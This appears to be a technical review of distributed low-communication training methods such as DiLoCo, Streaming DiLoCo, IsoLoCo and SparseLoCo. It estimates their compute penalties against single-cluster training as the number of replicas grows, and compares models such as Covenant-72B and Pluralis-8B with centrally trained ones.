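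A larger batch does not save FLOP, but it reduces the number of steps, so a developer with enough chips can finish sooner. As the batch grows past its best size, data-parallel training falls behind DiLoCo with two replicas, then four and eventually eight. The penalties in the table therefore apply when the single run has time to use its best batch size. If it has to use a very large batch to meet a deadline, splitting can do as well or better.

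Developers often train small models on far more than the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. Charles and colleagues tested 4 and 16 times that amount, with up to four replicas and without adjusting any settings. The curves of loss against compute stayed almost parallel, and one replica did slightly better than every other setup.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, give actual losses for a 1-billion-parameter model trained with a newer version of the method and H = 100:

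| Training tokens | Data-parallel | 2 replicas | 4 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.73 |
| 100 billion | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.54 |
| 250 billion | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.47 |

With two replicas, training did about as well as the single-cluster run throughout. With four, the gap in loss narrowed from 0.06 to 0.02 and then stopped narrowing. Extra text lowers the loss only slowly at 250 billion tokens, so closing even a 0.02 gap there would take about 1.3 times the tokens, compared with 1.2 times at 100 billion. Both multiples are rough because the paper rounds losses to two decimals. The four-replica runs also used twice the batch size and half as many steps as the two-replica runs, so the gap doesn't reflect the number of replicas alone.

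### Streaming DiLoCo

In ordinary DiLoCo, the replicas exchange the whole model at once and wait for the exchange to finish. Streaming DiLoCo makes three changes to ease this, each of which could make the model worse. Douillard and colleagues tested each change separately on a 500-million-parameter model with two replicas.

The first change is to synchronise a few layers at a time. Each group of layers still goes H steps between exchanges, but different groups exchange at different times. Groups of three layers offered a good compromise between quality and peak traffic. All layers must keep training between exchanges, because freezing those waiting to synchronise, as another method had proposed, raised the loss by 20%.

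The second change lets the replicas keep training during an exchange. Each replica has taken more steps by the time the averaged update arrives, so it sets its weights to the midpoint between its current weights and the updated shared ones. The update is slightly out of date, but delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. The main experiments used a one-step delay.

The third change is to send each number in the pseudo-gradient with four bits instead of 32. Each site still uses full precision to add up the numbers it receives. Douillard and colleagues found no loss of quality from this in any of their tests. Leaving out some of the numbers clearly reduced quality, especially when they chose which ones to omit at random. This makes sense, because coarse rounding preserves the direction and approximate size of each change, which are lost when a number is omitted.

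A model with 1 billion parameters, trained with all three changes on two replicas at H = 30, reached a loss of 2.48, compared with 2.49 for both ordinary DiLoCo and data-parallel training. The largest test, with 4 billion parameters and H = 100, reached a loss of 2.26, compared with 2.25 for data-parallel training. This suggests a penalty of about 1.1, although rounding means it could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.2. Scores on three simple benchmarks differed by about half a percentage point or less. The changes therefore seem to add almost nothing to DiLoCo's existing penalty.

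The interval, H, still matters in this version. At 1 billion parameters, raising H from 30 to 100 increased the loss by 0.02 with two replicas and 0.03 with four, which corresponds to about 1.2 and 1.3 times the compute. The increase was about the same at nearly every size from 35 million parameters up. That fits poorly with the finding by Charles and colleagues that larger models tolerate long intervals better, though differences this small are hard to compare after rounding. With four replicas and H = 100, the total penalty at 1 billion parameters was about 1.4 times the compute of data-parallel training. Horoi and colleagues likewise write that DiLoCo can beat data-parallel training with few replicas but loses quality at equal FLOP with more replicas or more inner steps.

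These comparisons leave several common situations untested. Charles and colleagues and both teams led by Douillard trained only dense models across several replicas. Kallusky and colleagues included mixture-of-experts models, but with a single replica. The benchmark results come from models straight after pretraining, so they don't show whether split and single-run models respond equally well to fine-tuning. Long intervals between synchronisations are also untested at the largest sizes. The 10-billion-parameter runs synchronised every 30 steps and the 4-billion-parameter streaming run every 100, while the 500-step interval DiLoCo is known for comes from models with at most 400 million parameters.

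## How does the gap grow with the number of sites?

The most careful comparison of DiLoCo with a single run went up to only eight replicas. That covers a company with a few data centres, but some developers hope to train models on thousands of small computers connected over the internet. In December 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated from a compute penalty of 1.5 at eight nodes to estimate a penalty of about 6 at 10,000. Newer experiments with up to 128 replicas suggest that this estimate is much too low for ordinary DiLoCo, whose penalty reached about 8 with only 64 replicas. Better optimisers reduce the penalty to about 2.4 at 96 replicas, at least for small models.

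### Extrapolating from eight replicas

Epoch AI's figure follows if every eightfold increase in the number of replicas, M, multiplies the penalty by 1.5:

penalty = 1.5^(log₈ M)

The estimate assumes that the penalty grows 1.5-fold with each 8-fold increase in the number of sites. Since 10,000 is 8^4.43, the penalty at 10,000 sites is 1.5^4.43, or 6.0. Epoch AI calls its own estimate naive.

Charles and colleagues published a formula that allows a similar calculation. They fitted DiLoCo's loss to the model size N and the number of replicas together:

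L ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Going from one replica to eight raises this loss by 2.4%. To cancel the increase with M replicas, the model has to grow by a factor of M^(0.0116/0.0985), or M^0.118. Compute grows as the square of model size, so the required compute rises by a factor of M^0.236, which is 1.6 for eight replicas and nearly 9 for 10,000.

The two estimates are similar because they use the same training runs, and both are uncertain. They extrapolate to 10,000 replicas, which is 1,250 times the largest number in the data. The penalty for eight replicas, relative to one, also depends on model size. It was 2.15 at 35 million parameters and 1.37 at 2.4 billion. If Epoch AI's method used these values instead of 1.5, the penalty for 10,000 replicas would be about 30 or about 4, respectively.

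Both formulas assume a constant factor, so that every doubling of the number of replicas has about the same effect on the loss. This assumption is doubtful too. At 2.4 billion parameters, going from one replica to two raised the loss by 0.006, from two to four by 0.009, and from four to eight by 0.019. At six of the seven model sizes that Charles and colleagues tuned fully, each doubling raised the loss by more than the one before.

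Charles and colleagues also tried three more flexible formulas. The one that best predicted their results at 2.4 billion parameters was L ≈ A × N^(α + βM) + C, with an average error of 0.25% instead of 0.44%. In this formula, α is negative because larger models do better, and β is positive because adding replicas makes results worse. With enough replicas, the exponent becomes positive and the formula predicts that larger models do worse. It therefore seems to be useless far beyond eight replicas, even though it fits well up to that number.

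### DiLoCo with up to 128 replicas

Horoi and colleagues measured the loss with many more replicas. They trained models with 178 and 512 million parameters on DCLM, a collection of web text, using 20 tokens per parameter and synchronising the replicas every 30 steps. They kept the total batch size the same for any number of replicas, so every run of a given model size used the same number of FLOP. They tuned the outer optimiser on the smaller model and reused its settings on the larger one, adjusting only the inner learning rate.

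The table gives the results for the larger model. The measured penalty is calculated by comparing each loss with that of single-replica DiLoCo, using the slope between the single-replica runs at the two model sizes.

| Replicas | Loss at 512 million parameters | Measured penalty | Epoch AI's method | Joint fit from Charles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.630 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.639 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
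| 4 | 2.653 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 2.675 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 2.706 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 2.767 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 64 | 2.863 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Both formulas are close to the measured penalty up to 16 replicas, but at 64 the measured penalty is about three times as large as either predicts. That result hardly depends on the choice of slope, because the 178-million-parameter model reached almost the same loss (2.869) with one replica and about an eighth of the compute. Dividing the work among 64 replicas cancelled nearly all the benefit of training the larger model.

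At 178 million parameters, Horoi and colleagues used up to 128 replicas, at which point the loss was 16.5% higher than in a data-parallel run. Under the power law from Charles and colleagues, the penalty relative to one replica was about 27-fold. That is still far better than the roughly 128-fold penalty of training 128 separate models and keeping the best one.

Poor tuning makes the deterioration look worse. *LACCO* (2026) tested DiLoCo on a model with 134 million parameters, also with an interval of 30 steps, but kept the other settings constant as the number of replicas changed. Going from two replicas to 16 raised the loss from 2.941 to 3.143, or 6.9%. In the tuned runs by Horoi and colleagues at 178 million parameters, the same change raised it by 4.3%. Under the same power law, the 6.9% increase multiplies the penalty by about 4.0, and the 4.3% increase multiplies it by about 2.4.

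The LACCO experiments also show that some ways of hiding communication delays become much more harmful as the number of replicas grows. In "eager" DiLoCo, a replica uses its own latest update until the newest average arrives. With two replicas, that update makes up half of the average anyway, and the loss was only slightly higher than with ordinary DiLoCo. With 16 replicas, the loss was nearly 10% higher. The paper's method, which applies only updates that all replicas share, kept the loss within 1% of DiLoCo's throughout.

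All these runs keep the total batch fixed, so each replica's share shrinks as replicas are added. At 178 million parameters, the batch contained 256 sequences of text, so each of 128 replicas had only two per step. A developer could enlarge the total batch instead, but then the same data would allow fewer steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* compared the two options with 16 replicas and found somewhat higher perplexity with the larger total batch.

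Even at the best total batch size, each replica processes few tokens per step when there are many replicas. In the joint fits by Charles and colleagues, the best total batch grows only as M^0.34, where M is the number of replicas, so each replica's share shrinks as M^(−0.66). With 10,000 replicas, each would get about 1/440 of the best batch for a single replica. If that single-replica batch were one to ten million tokens, each share would be roughly 2,300 to 23,000 tokens, or between one and eleven sequences of the length used in these experiments.

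### Why more replicas add error

Small batches matter because DiLoCo applies each replica's optimiser before averaging, while data-parallel training averages the gradients first. With plain SGD, the order makes no difference to a single step, since the update is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate.

AdamW also divides by the square root of its running average of squared gradients, the second moment. Suppose two replicas compute gradients of +3 and −1 for the same weight. Data-parallel training averages them to +1 and records a square of 1. Separate replicas record squares of 9 and 1, which average 5, so on average they divide by a larger number. The distortion is greatest for the weights with the noisiest gradients, and with a fixed total batch, each added replica makes the individual gradients noisier.

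Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, isolated this effect by having the replicas average their weights after every step, without outer momentum. This saves no communication, but it gives the replicas no time to drift apart. With AdamW and 64 replicas, the loss of a 178-million-parameter model was still 9.6% higher than in a data-parallel run. When the replicas averaged every 30 steps and used outer momentum, it was 11.4% higher. Because the outer optimisers also differ, the comparison doesn't show exactly how much of the gap each cause accounts for, but much of it evidently does not come from drift. This may help to explain why DiLoCo did worst in the tests by Charles and colleagues when it synchronised at every step.

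Belilovsky and colleagues divide the error into two parts. Let d be the average update that data-parallel training would make over a round, and let Δ be the average of the replicas' updates, multiplied by a constant that allows for a different learning rate. Along any direction q in the space of weights,

average of [q·(Δ − d)]² = (q·b)² + variance of (q·Δ)

Here b is the difference between the average value of Δ and d. The first term, the mean mismatch, would remain even if one repeated the round many times and averaged the results. The second term, the stochastic error, comes from the particular text that each replica happened to draw.

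To compare the mean mismatch with the stochastic error, they repeatedly restarted training from the same checkpoint with different data. Along the noisiest directions, the mean mismatch was on average 19% as large as the stochastic error for AdamW, and less for the other optimisers. They conclude that noise is the main problem. However, they measured this with eight replicas, and under their theory the mean mismatch can grow as replicas are added.

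A second source of noise appears when replicas take several steps alone, even with plain SGD. Agarwala (2026), in *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers*, worked it out for a simplified version of DiLoCo, with SGD inside each replica and no momentum, on a linear regression problem where the expected loss can be calculated exactly. The noise produced in one round is a sum of terms with the coefficients

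aₛ = η² × γ^(2s) × M^(s−1) / B^s

γ is the inner learning rate, η is the outer learning rate, B is the total batch, and s runs from 1 to the number of steps in the round. The first term doesn't depend on M. Each replica's gradient is M times as noisy as the whole batch's gradient, but averaging M replicas cancels that exactly. The later terms describe noise that compounds within the round. A noisy step moves a replica slightly off course, the next noisy step starts from there, and averaging only at the end removes less of this compounded noise. These terms grow with M, so at a fixed total batch, more replicas produce more noise unless the learning rates change.

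Agarwala shows that dividing the inner learning rate by √M and multiplying the outer one by √M removes M from every coefficient. With this change, training with several replicas resembled training with one in the linear problem and in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The match is approximate and fails when M or the learning rate is large.

Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate for language models rises with the number of replicas, M, as the theory suggests. But the best inner rate also rose, roughly as M^0.29, which departs from the theory. This limits how directly a developer can apply the theory but does not refute it, because they used AdamW and let the total batch grow with M.

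### Optimisers that lose less

The simplest remedy is to give AdamW a longer memory. A constant called β₂ sets how slowly old squared gradients fade from the running average, and with a value of 0.95 the average covers about 20 steps. When batches shrink, each step supplies less evidence about the typical size of a gradient. Belilovsky and colleagues therefore keep the memory constant in tokens by setting

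β₂(M) = β₂(M₀)^(M₀/M)

where M₀ is a number of replicas for which a good value is known. If 0.95 suits eight replicas, the rule gives about 0.994 for 64, which covers roughly 156 steps. They prove that this also stops their upper bound on AdamW's one-step mean mismatch from growing with the number of replicas. With 64 replicas at 512 million parameters, changing β₂ alone lowered DiLoCo's loss from 2.884 to 2.849. This 1.2% reduction is equivalent to about a third more compute.

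Another remedy changes how the sites combine their updates. The update to a weight matrix can be split into perpendicular directions, each with a size called a singular value, and a few directions often dominate. Horoi and colleagues' method, IsoLoCo, replaces all the singular values of the averaged update with their mean before applying outer momentum. In a test with eight replicas of a 178-million-parameter model, this lowered the loss from 2.950 to 2.889. Reducing only the singular values above the mean gave a loss of 2.894, while raising only those below it gave 2.931, so most of the benefit comes from shrinking the largest values.

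IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo grows with the number of replicas. At 512 million parameters and 64 replicas, its loss was 2.716, against 2.863 for DiLoCo. The penalty relative to IsoLoCo with one replica was about 1.2 for eight replicas, 1.4 for 16, 2.1 for 32 and 3.0 for 64. With 16 replicas, IsoLoCo had a slightly lower loss than a data-parallel AdamW run (2.628 against 2.633), but a single run with the same outer step reached 2.589.

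Developers can also replace AdamW inside each replica. Thérien and colleagues proposed this in 2025 in *MuLoCo*, which uses the optimiser Muon to equalise the singular values much as IsoLoCo does, but at every inner step. They found that the replicas' updates agreed better and that the method trained better models than DiLoCo at a range of sizes. Horoi and colleagues combined Muon with IsoLoCo and got the lowest loss of any method they tried with 32 or more replicas. With 128 replicas, the loss was 1.6% lower than with MuLoCo and 0.9% lower than with IsoLoCo using AdamW.

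Belilovsky and colleagues compared several optimisers inside DiLoCo with up to 96 replicas. The best were SOAP and SPlus, which both track how the gradients of different weights vary together. The next table gives their results for 512 million parameters and 96 replicas. The penalties are interpolated from single-cluster runs at 178 and 512 million parameters, except AdamW's, which fall outside that range and are rougher estimates.

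| Inner optimiser | Single-cluster loss | Loss with 96 replicas | Increase | Penalty against the same optimiser | Penalty against the best single run (SOAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.958 | 12% | 16 | 25 |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.787 | 7.7% | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.676 | 4.4% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.663 | 2.1% | 1.6 | 2.4 |

SPlus appears to lose very little from splitting partly because its single-cluster baseline is weak. On a single cluster, SPlus needs about 1.5 times as much compute as SOAP to reach the same loss. A developer with one large cluster would choose SOAP, so the fairest comparison is between the best split run (2.663) and the best single run (2.563). The split run's loss is 3.9% higher, and the penalty is about 2.4. Epoch AI's method happens to give the same penalty for 96 replicas, although its starting point came from AdamW.

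The same comparison with the best optimiser at each number of replicas gives penalties of about 1.15 for eight, 1.4 for 16, 1.6 for 32 and 2.0 for 64. The penalty grows much more slowly than with AdamW. If it kept rising at the average rate between eight and 64 replicas, it would reach about 9 at 10,000. This is as much a guess as the earlier extrapolations, and the last few doublings already raised the penalty somewhat more than the first.

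These penalties are uncertain for several reasons. With the slope from Charles and colleagues, AdamW's penalty against its own baseline is 10 instead of 16, while the others change little. AdamW may also have been poorly tuned. Its loss with 64 replicas is 2.881 in the main comparison but 2.849 in the separate test of β₂, and using the lower loss reduces the penalty from about 8 to about 6. However, the single runs had to use the same batch size as the split runs, about two million tokens. Charles and colleagues found that a single AdamW run does best with a smaller batch than DiLoCo does, so a better-tuned baseline could increase the penalties.

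### Why spreading the noise helps

Belilovsky and colleagues attribute the success of SOAP and SPlus to "whitening", which means making the noise in an update equally strong in every direction. If the total variance is τ and there are d directions, the variance in the noisiest direction is at least τ/d, and it equals τ/d only when every direction has the same variance. Whitening therefore minimizes the noise in the worst direction without reducing the total.

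AdamW rescales each weight separately. This leaves correlations between weights intact, so noise that pushes many weights in the same combination remains strong. An older optimiser called Shampoo keeps running records of how the rows and columns of each gradient matrix vary together, but its standard form corrects for them only partly. SOAP uses the same records to rotate the update into directions that are roughly uncorrelated, and runs Adam there. SPlus makes the same rotation and then keeps only the signs:

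update = Q_L × sign(Q_Lᵀ × G × Q_R) × Q_Rᵀ

G is the running average of the gradient matrix, and Q_L and Q_R are the rotations. SPlus ignores sizes, so it doesn't have to estimate them from small, noisy batches. This may be why it overtakes SOAP when there are many replicas. Both methods need extra memory for the records.

Measurements partway through training support this account. Belilovsky and colleagues calculated how unevenly the noise was distributed after one local step with 64 replicas, with zero meaning perfectly even. The scores were 35 for AdamW, 3.8 for Muon, 2.3 for SOAP and 0.43 for SPlus. Uneven noise does more damage if it lies in directions where the loss rises steeply. For AdamW, the loss curved 460 to 730 times as sharply along the noisiest direction as along a random one. The ratio was 47 to 100 for Muon, about 5 for SOAP and 1.5 for SPlus.

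These scores are in the same order as the losses, but that does not prove the cause. The team measured only a few of the weight matrices, at one point in training, when each optimiser had already produced a different model. Muon also fits the pattern poorly when the replicas average after every step. Its loss with 64 replicas was then 19.6% higher than on a single cluster, twice AdamW's increase, even though its noise was far more even. Belilovsky and colleagues suspect that the change of outer optimiser affected Muon more than the others. SOAP and SPlus kept their advantage in this test, with increases of 5.0% and 2.1%.

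### Does the gap shrink as models grow?

All the runs described here with more than 16 replicas used models of at most 512 million parameters, so the penalty for that many replicas at larger sizes depends on whether the gap keeps shrinking as models grow. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compared a fault-tolerant version of DiLoCo with data-parallel training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and found that DiLoCo with eight replicas did as well on benchmarks at every size. But benchmarks could easily miss a 1% difference in loss, which is the gap Charles and colleagues measured for eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters.

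With 64 replicas, the gap also narrowed as the model grew from 178 to 512 million parameters. Relative to each optimiser's baseline, it fell from 11.4% to 8.9% for AdamW, from 8.4% to 5.9% for Muon, from 4.8% to 3.4% for SOAP and from 3.1% to 1.4% for SPlus. But Belilovsky and colleagues also gave the larger model a batch four times as big, so each replica had 16 sequences per step instead of four. Small batches are a main cause of the gap, so the larger batch may explain more of the improvement than the larger model does. Developers generally use bigger batches for bigger models, so large runs could benefit either way, but only as long as batches keep growing.

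The advantage of better aggregation may also shrink as models get larger. With eight replicas, IsoLoCo's loss was 2.4% lower than DiLoCo's at 512 million parameters and 1.2% lower at a billion. Horoi and colleagues expect IsoLoCo to stay ahead in larger models, but by a smaller margin.

Longer synchronisation intervals are a further difficulty because distant sites need them most. Charles and colleagues found that long intervals harm larger models less, but the experiments in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* suggest the opposite. An interval of 1,000 steps did little harm at 160 million parameters but noticeably more at 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest model was trained on a different dataset, which could explain some of the difference.

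The newer methods do not solve this problem. With eight replicas at 178 million parameters, lengthening the synchronisation interval from 30 to 240 steps raised DiLoCo's loss from 2.950 to 3.008 and IsoLoCo's from 2.889 to 2.991, so IsoLoCo's advantage fell from 2.1% to 0.6%. Belilovsky and colleagues tested SOAP and SPlus only at intervals of one and 30 steps, so the low penalties they found at 64 and 96 replicas may not hold for sites that synchronise every few hundred steps.

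## Do large models trained this way perform like centrally trained ones?

Several groups have trained large models, including one with 72 billion parameters, at sites that synchronise rarely. These models score about as well as some centrally trained models of similar size. But most of these comparisons are with older models trained on different data, so a 1.5-fold compute penalty could easily go unnoticed. The best evidence comes from Google, which trained models with up to 9 billion parameters both ways on the same data. The benchmark scores differed by no more than repeated runs of the same method might. That makes a twofold penalty unlikely, but a 1.2- or 1.3-fold penalty is still possible.

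### Scores against other developers' models

An important early example was INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training it on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The computers came from 30 independent providers and were spread across up to 14 sites on three continents. The team used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32, which together cut the traffic 400-fold. The report calls the model's performance comparable to that of data-parallel training.

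The largest run of this kind so far followed in March 2026. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens and let anyone with suitable computers join. An average of about 17 participants, and at most 20, contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps between exchanges.

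Lidin and colleagues also gave six models the same seven multiple-choice tests under the same conditions. The table shows each model's average score across the seven tests and its score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. The FLOP figures come from the usual formula.

| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | split | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7 | 57.7 |
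| LLaMA-2-7B | one cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10²³ | 41.7 | 61.3 |
| Psyche Consilience | split | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | split | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 69.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | one cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | one cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 71.3 |

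Covenant-72B matched K2 with 13% less compute, and came within two points of LLaMA-2-70B with 43% less. But it had better training data than LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, and this could have offset any loss from splitting the training. Covenant-72B trained mainly on DCLM, a web collection published in 2024, and finished with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text that included instructions, code and mathematics. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled, and attribute most of the differences in scores to data and training recipes.

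Differences in training recipe can outweigh large differences in compute. Consilience, another split run, used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all seven tests, and its MMLU score is what random guessing would give. LLaMA-2-70B used 1.5 times as much compute as K2 and averaged only two points more. So if split training needed 1.5 times as much compute to match a single run, a table like this one would not show it.

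The evidence from INTELLECT-1 is no clearer, because the result depends on which centrally trained model it is compared with. It scored lower than LLaMA-2-7B on every test, even though LLaMA-2-7B was older and used only 1.4 times as much compute. But Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centrally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute.

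### Compressing the updates

These runs also compress what the sites send each other, which could make a model worse in addition to the effect of infrequent synchronisation. Covenant-72B used a method called SparseLoCo. At the end of a round, each participant divides its displacement Δ (the change in its weights since the last exchange) into blocks of 4,096 numbers. It sends only the 64 largest numbers in each block, rounded to 2 bits, and keeps a record e of everything it left out:

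sent = Q(Top-k(β × e + Δ))

e ← β × e + Δ − sent

Top-k selects the largest numbers, and Q rounds them. β is set to 0.95, so old leftovers fade slowly. Each number sent also needs 12 bits to mark its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

Keeping unsent changes for later rounds is called error feedback. Suppose a weight changes by 0.3 every round, but a participant only sends totals above 1. The unsent changes accumulate until the fourth round, when their total passes 1 and the participant sends it. Small changes that continue in the same direction are therefore delayed rather than lost, while changes that reverse from round to round mostly cancel out.

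There is no uncompressed run for comparison, so it is unknown how much this compression harms a 72-billion-parameter model. Lidin and colleagues cite earlier work in which SparseLoCo outperformed DiLoCo. They also mention small experiments in which SparseLoCo scored higher on some benchmarks than ordinary AdamW training on the same data, but they give no figures.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a Google paper, tested rounding alone by training a 2-billion-parameter model with eight replicas and reducing each number in the updates from 16 bits to 4, 2 or 1. With 4 bits, validation loss rose by 0.09%, which about 2% more compute would offset under the power law from Charles and colleagues. With 2 bits, it rose by 32%, far worse than training with one replica and leaving the other seven idle. With 1 bit, it rose by 83%, and the model averaged zero on tests involving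 images.

Covenant-72B also used 2 bits and still became a capable model. Error feedback is a likely reason, although the two methods differ in other ways. Douillard and colleagues also found no loss of quality with Streaming DiLoCo at 4 bits, so there seems to be little left to gain at that precision.

### Compressing the activations

In all the runs described so far, each site holds the whole model. A developer can instead give each participant only some of the layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. The participants then have to send each other activations (the numbers that represent each token as it passes from layer to layer) over the internet, and send the matching gradients back.

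In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines joined the company's own, with about 60 taking part at a time. The model was trained on 500 billion tokens using 3.1 × 10²² FLOP. It represents each token with 5,120 numbers, but participants exchanged only about 51 of them, a 100-fold reduction.

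The compression is possible because of the way the model is built. The last step in computing what a layer adds is multiplication by a weight matrix W. In Pluralis-8B, every such matrix has the form

W = Z × Uᵀ

Every layer uses the same matrix U, which defines 51 directions, and training adjusts Z, so whatever a layer adds must be a combination of those directions. The sender subtracts the fixed part of each token's representation, which the receiver already knows, and sends the remainder as 51 coordinates. The receiver can then reconstruct all 5,120 numbers exactly.

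No information is lost in transmission, but the restriction could make the model less capable, since its layers can write to only 1% of the available directions. There is little evidence on whether it does. Avraham and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a similar restriction for about 10,000 steps, and its loss curve matched that of a reference run they describe only as centralised and data-parallel. The learning rate was still at about 94% of its peak when training ended, so a difference that emerges as the rate falls would not have appeared.

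The larger run, Pluralis-8B, does not show whether models trained this way perform like centrally trained ones. Avraham and colleagues compared it with a reference run on one reliable cluster, but gave the reference the same restricted layers and infrequent averaging. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of unequal and unreliable machines. That effect was small, with the reference having a slightly lower loss over its 27,000 steps, fewer than half of the 60,000 in the full run. When many contributors left the full run at once around step 40,000, its loss rose but recovered within a few thousand steps.

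Infrequent averaging may also have hurt performance. Several machines held copies of the same layers and averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. During the run, the copies moved apart slightly more than their average moved between snapshots. Avraham and colleagues take this as a sign that averaging more often could help.

Copies of a layer that have diverged also cause a problem specific to this design. In an experiment with the 1-billion-parameter model, the system sometimes ran the backward pass through a different copy of a layer than the forward pass. This made the gradients slightly wrong, and after 8,000 steps the loss was about 0.4 higher. Pluralis-8B avoided this by normally returning each batch to the same machines for the backward pass.

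Pluralis-8B's final training loss of 2.41 is hard to compare with other models' losses. The team planned the learning-rate schedule for about 155,000 steps but stopped at 60,000, when the rate was still about 63% of its peak. A cooldown, in which the rate is gradually lowered, would probably have reduced the loss further. Avraham and colleagues chose loss as their measure because they wanted to test the system, not to produce a leading model.

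They also report that the run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of chip capacity as a centralised baseline. This shortfall is lost time and would not count towards the compute penalty, because idle chips perform no FLOP.

### Comparisons on the same data

The Google study is the most useful evidence about finished models because it has a matched baseline. The team trained the same models on the same mixture of text and images, once with data-parallel training and once with its own version of DiLoCo.

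Their version, Decoupled DiLoCo, is asynchronous, meaning that no replica waits for the others. As in Streaming DiLoCo, the replicas exchange the model one fragment at a time, here over 24 steps, but they do so through a central synchroniser. The synchroniser can proceed as soon as one replica has reported, but uses any spare time to wait briefly for more. It then gives each replica the weight

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

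This favours replicas that have processed more text since the last exchange, particularly if they used large batches.

The brief wait was important. With replicas of unequal speed and no waiting, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 51.4 on text tests and 25.7 on image tests. With the brief wait, it averaged 55.3 and 37.0, compared with 54.4 and 37.6 when the synchroniser waited for all eight replicas. Asynchronous training can therefore make a model considerably worse if the developer combines too few replicas at a time.

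The team also changed how the synchroniser averages the replicas' updates. These updates are almost perpendicular to one another, so the average of M updates is about √M times shorter than each of them. The synchroniser therefore averages their lengths and directions separately, which restores the length. This is much like multiplying the outer learning rate by √M, which Agarwala recommends on theoretical grounds. With 16 replicas, the change raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the image score from 28.2 to 33.6.

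The next table compares Decoupled DiLoCo using eight replicas with data-parallel training. Each score is an average over seven tests. The last model is a mixture of experts with 2.8 billion active parameters.

| Model | Tokens | Text: data-parallel | Text: split | Images: data-parallel | Images: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 2 billion | 260 billion | 61.8 | 62.1 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
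| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

The split models were slightly behind in some comparisons and slightly ahead in others. For the smallest model, the gap closed as the number of tokens grew. The team concludes that a larger budget helps its method more than it helps data-parallel training, but the differences are too small to show this reliably.

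The results for the smallest model also give a rough idea of how large a penalty these tests could miss. Training it on 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 260 billion raised the data-parallel text score by 2.7 points, or about 1.2 points per doubling. Data-parallel runs of the 5-billion-parameter model that differed only in the rate of simulated hardware failures varied by 0.4 points, which is equivalent to about 1.3 times the compute if the same slope applies. A twofold compute penalty should therefore have shown up as a consistent gap of about a point. A 1.26-fold penalty, which is what Charles and colleagues' losses imply for eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters, could easily have been missed.

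Split training could have caused particular trouble for the mixture of experts, because the developer has to keep the router from sending too many tokens to the same few experts, and each replica can balance only its own tokens. This limit did not seem to matter much at the sizes tested. A larger model with 3.8 billion active parameters also performed about as well with eight replicas as with data-parallel training.

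Training split across 16 replicas did not clearly match data-parallel training. With 26 billion tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 54.5 on text, close to the data-parallel run's 55.1, but 33.6 on images against 38.2. This gap fits the general pattern of penalties rising with the number of sites, though the team expects larger models and longer training to reduce it.

The largest of these models by compute, with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, took only about 3 × 10²² FLOP. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a matched test of a 107-billion-parameter model, with compressed updates exchanged every 125 steps. But each run lasted only 4,000 steps, so the comparison is better evidence of the early speed of training than of the quality of a finished model.

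### Later stages of training

A split model might match a single-run model after pretraining but respond less well to post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that usually follow. The Google team tested this by giving the same light post-training to one single-run version and two split versions of its 5-billion-parameter model. It had trained one of the split versions with frequent simulated hardware failures.

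| Pretraining | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GMMLU (many languages) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 21.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Split | 18.6 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| Split, with failures | 18.3 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

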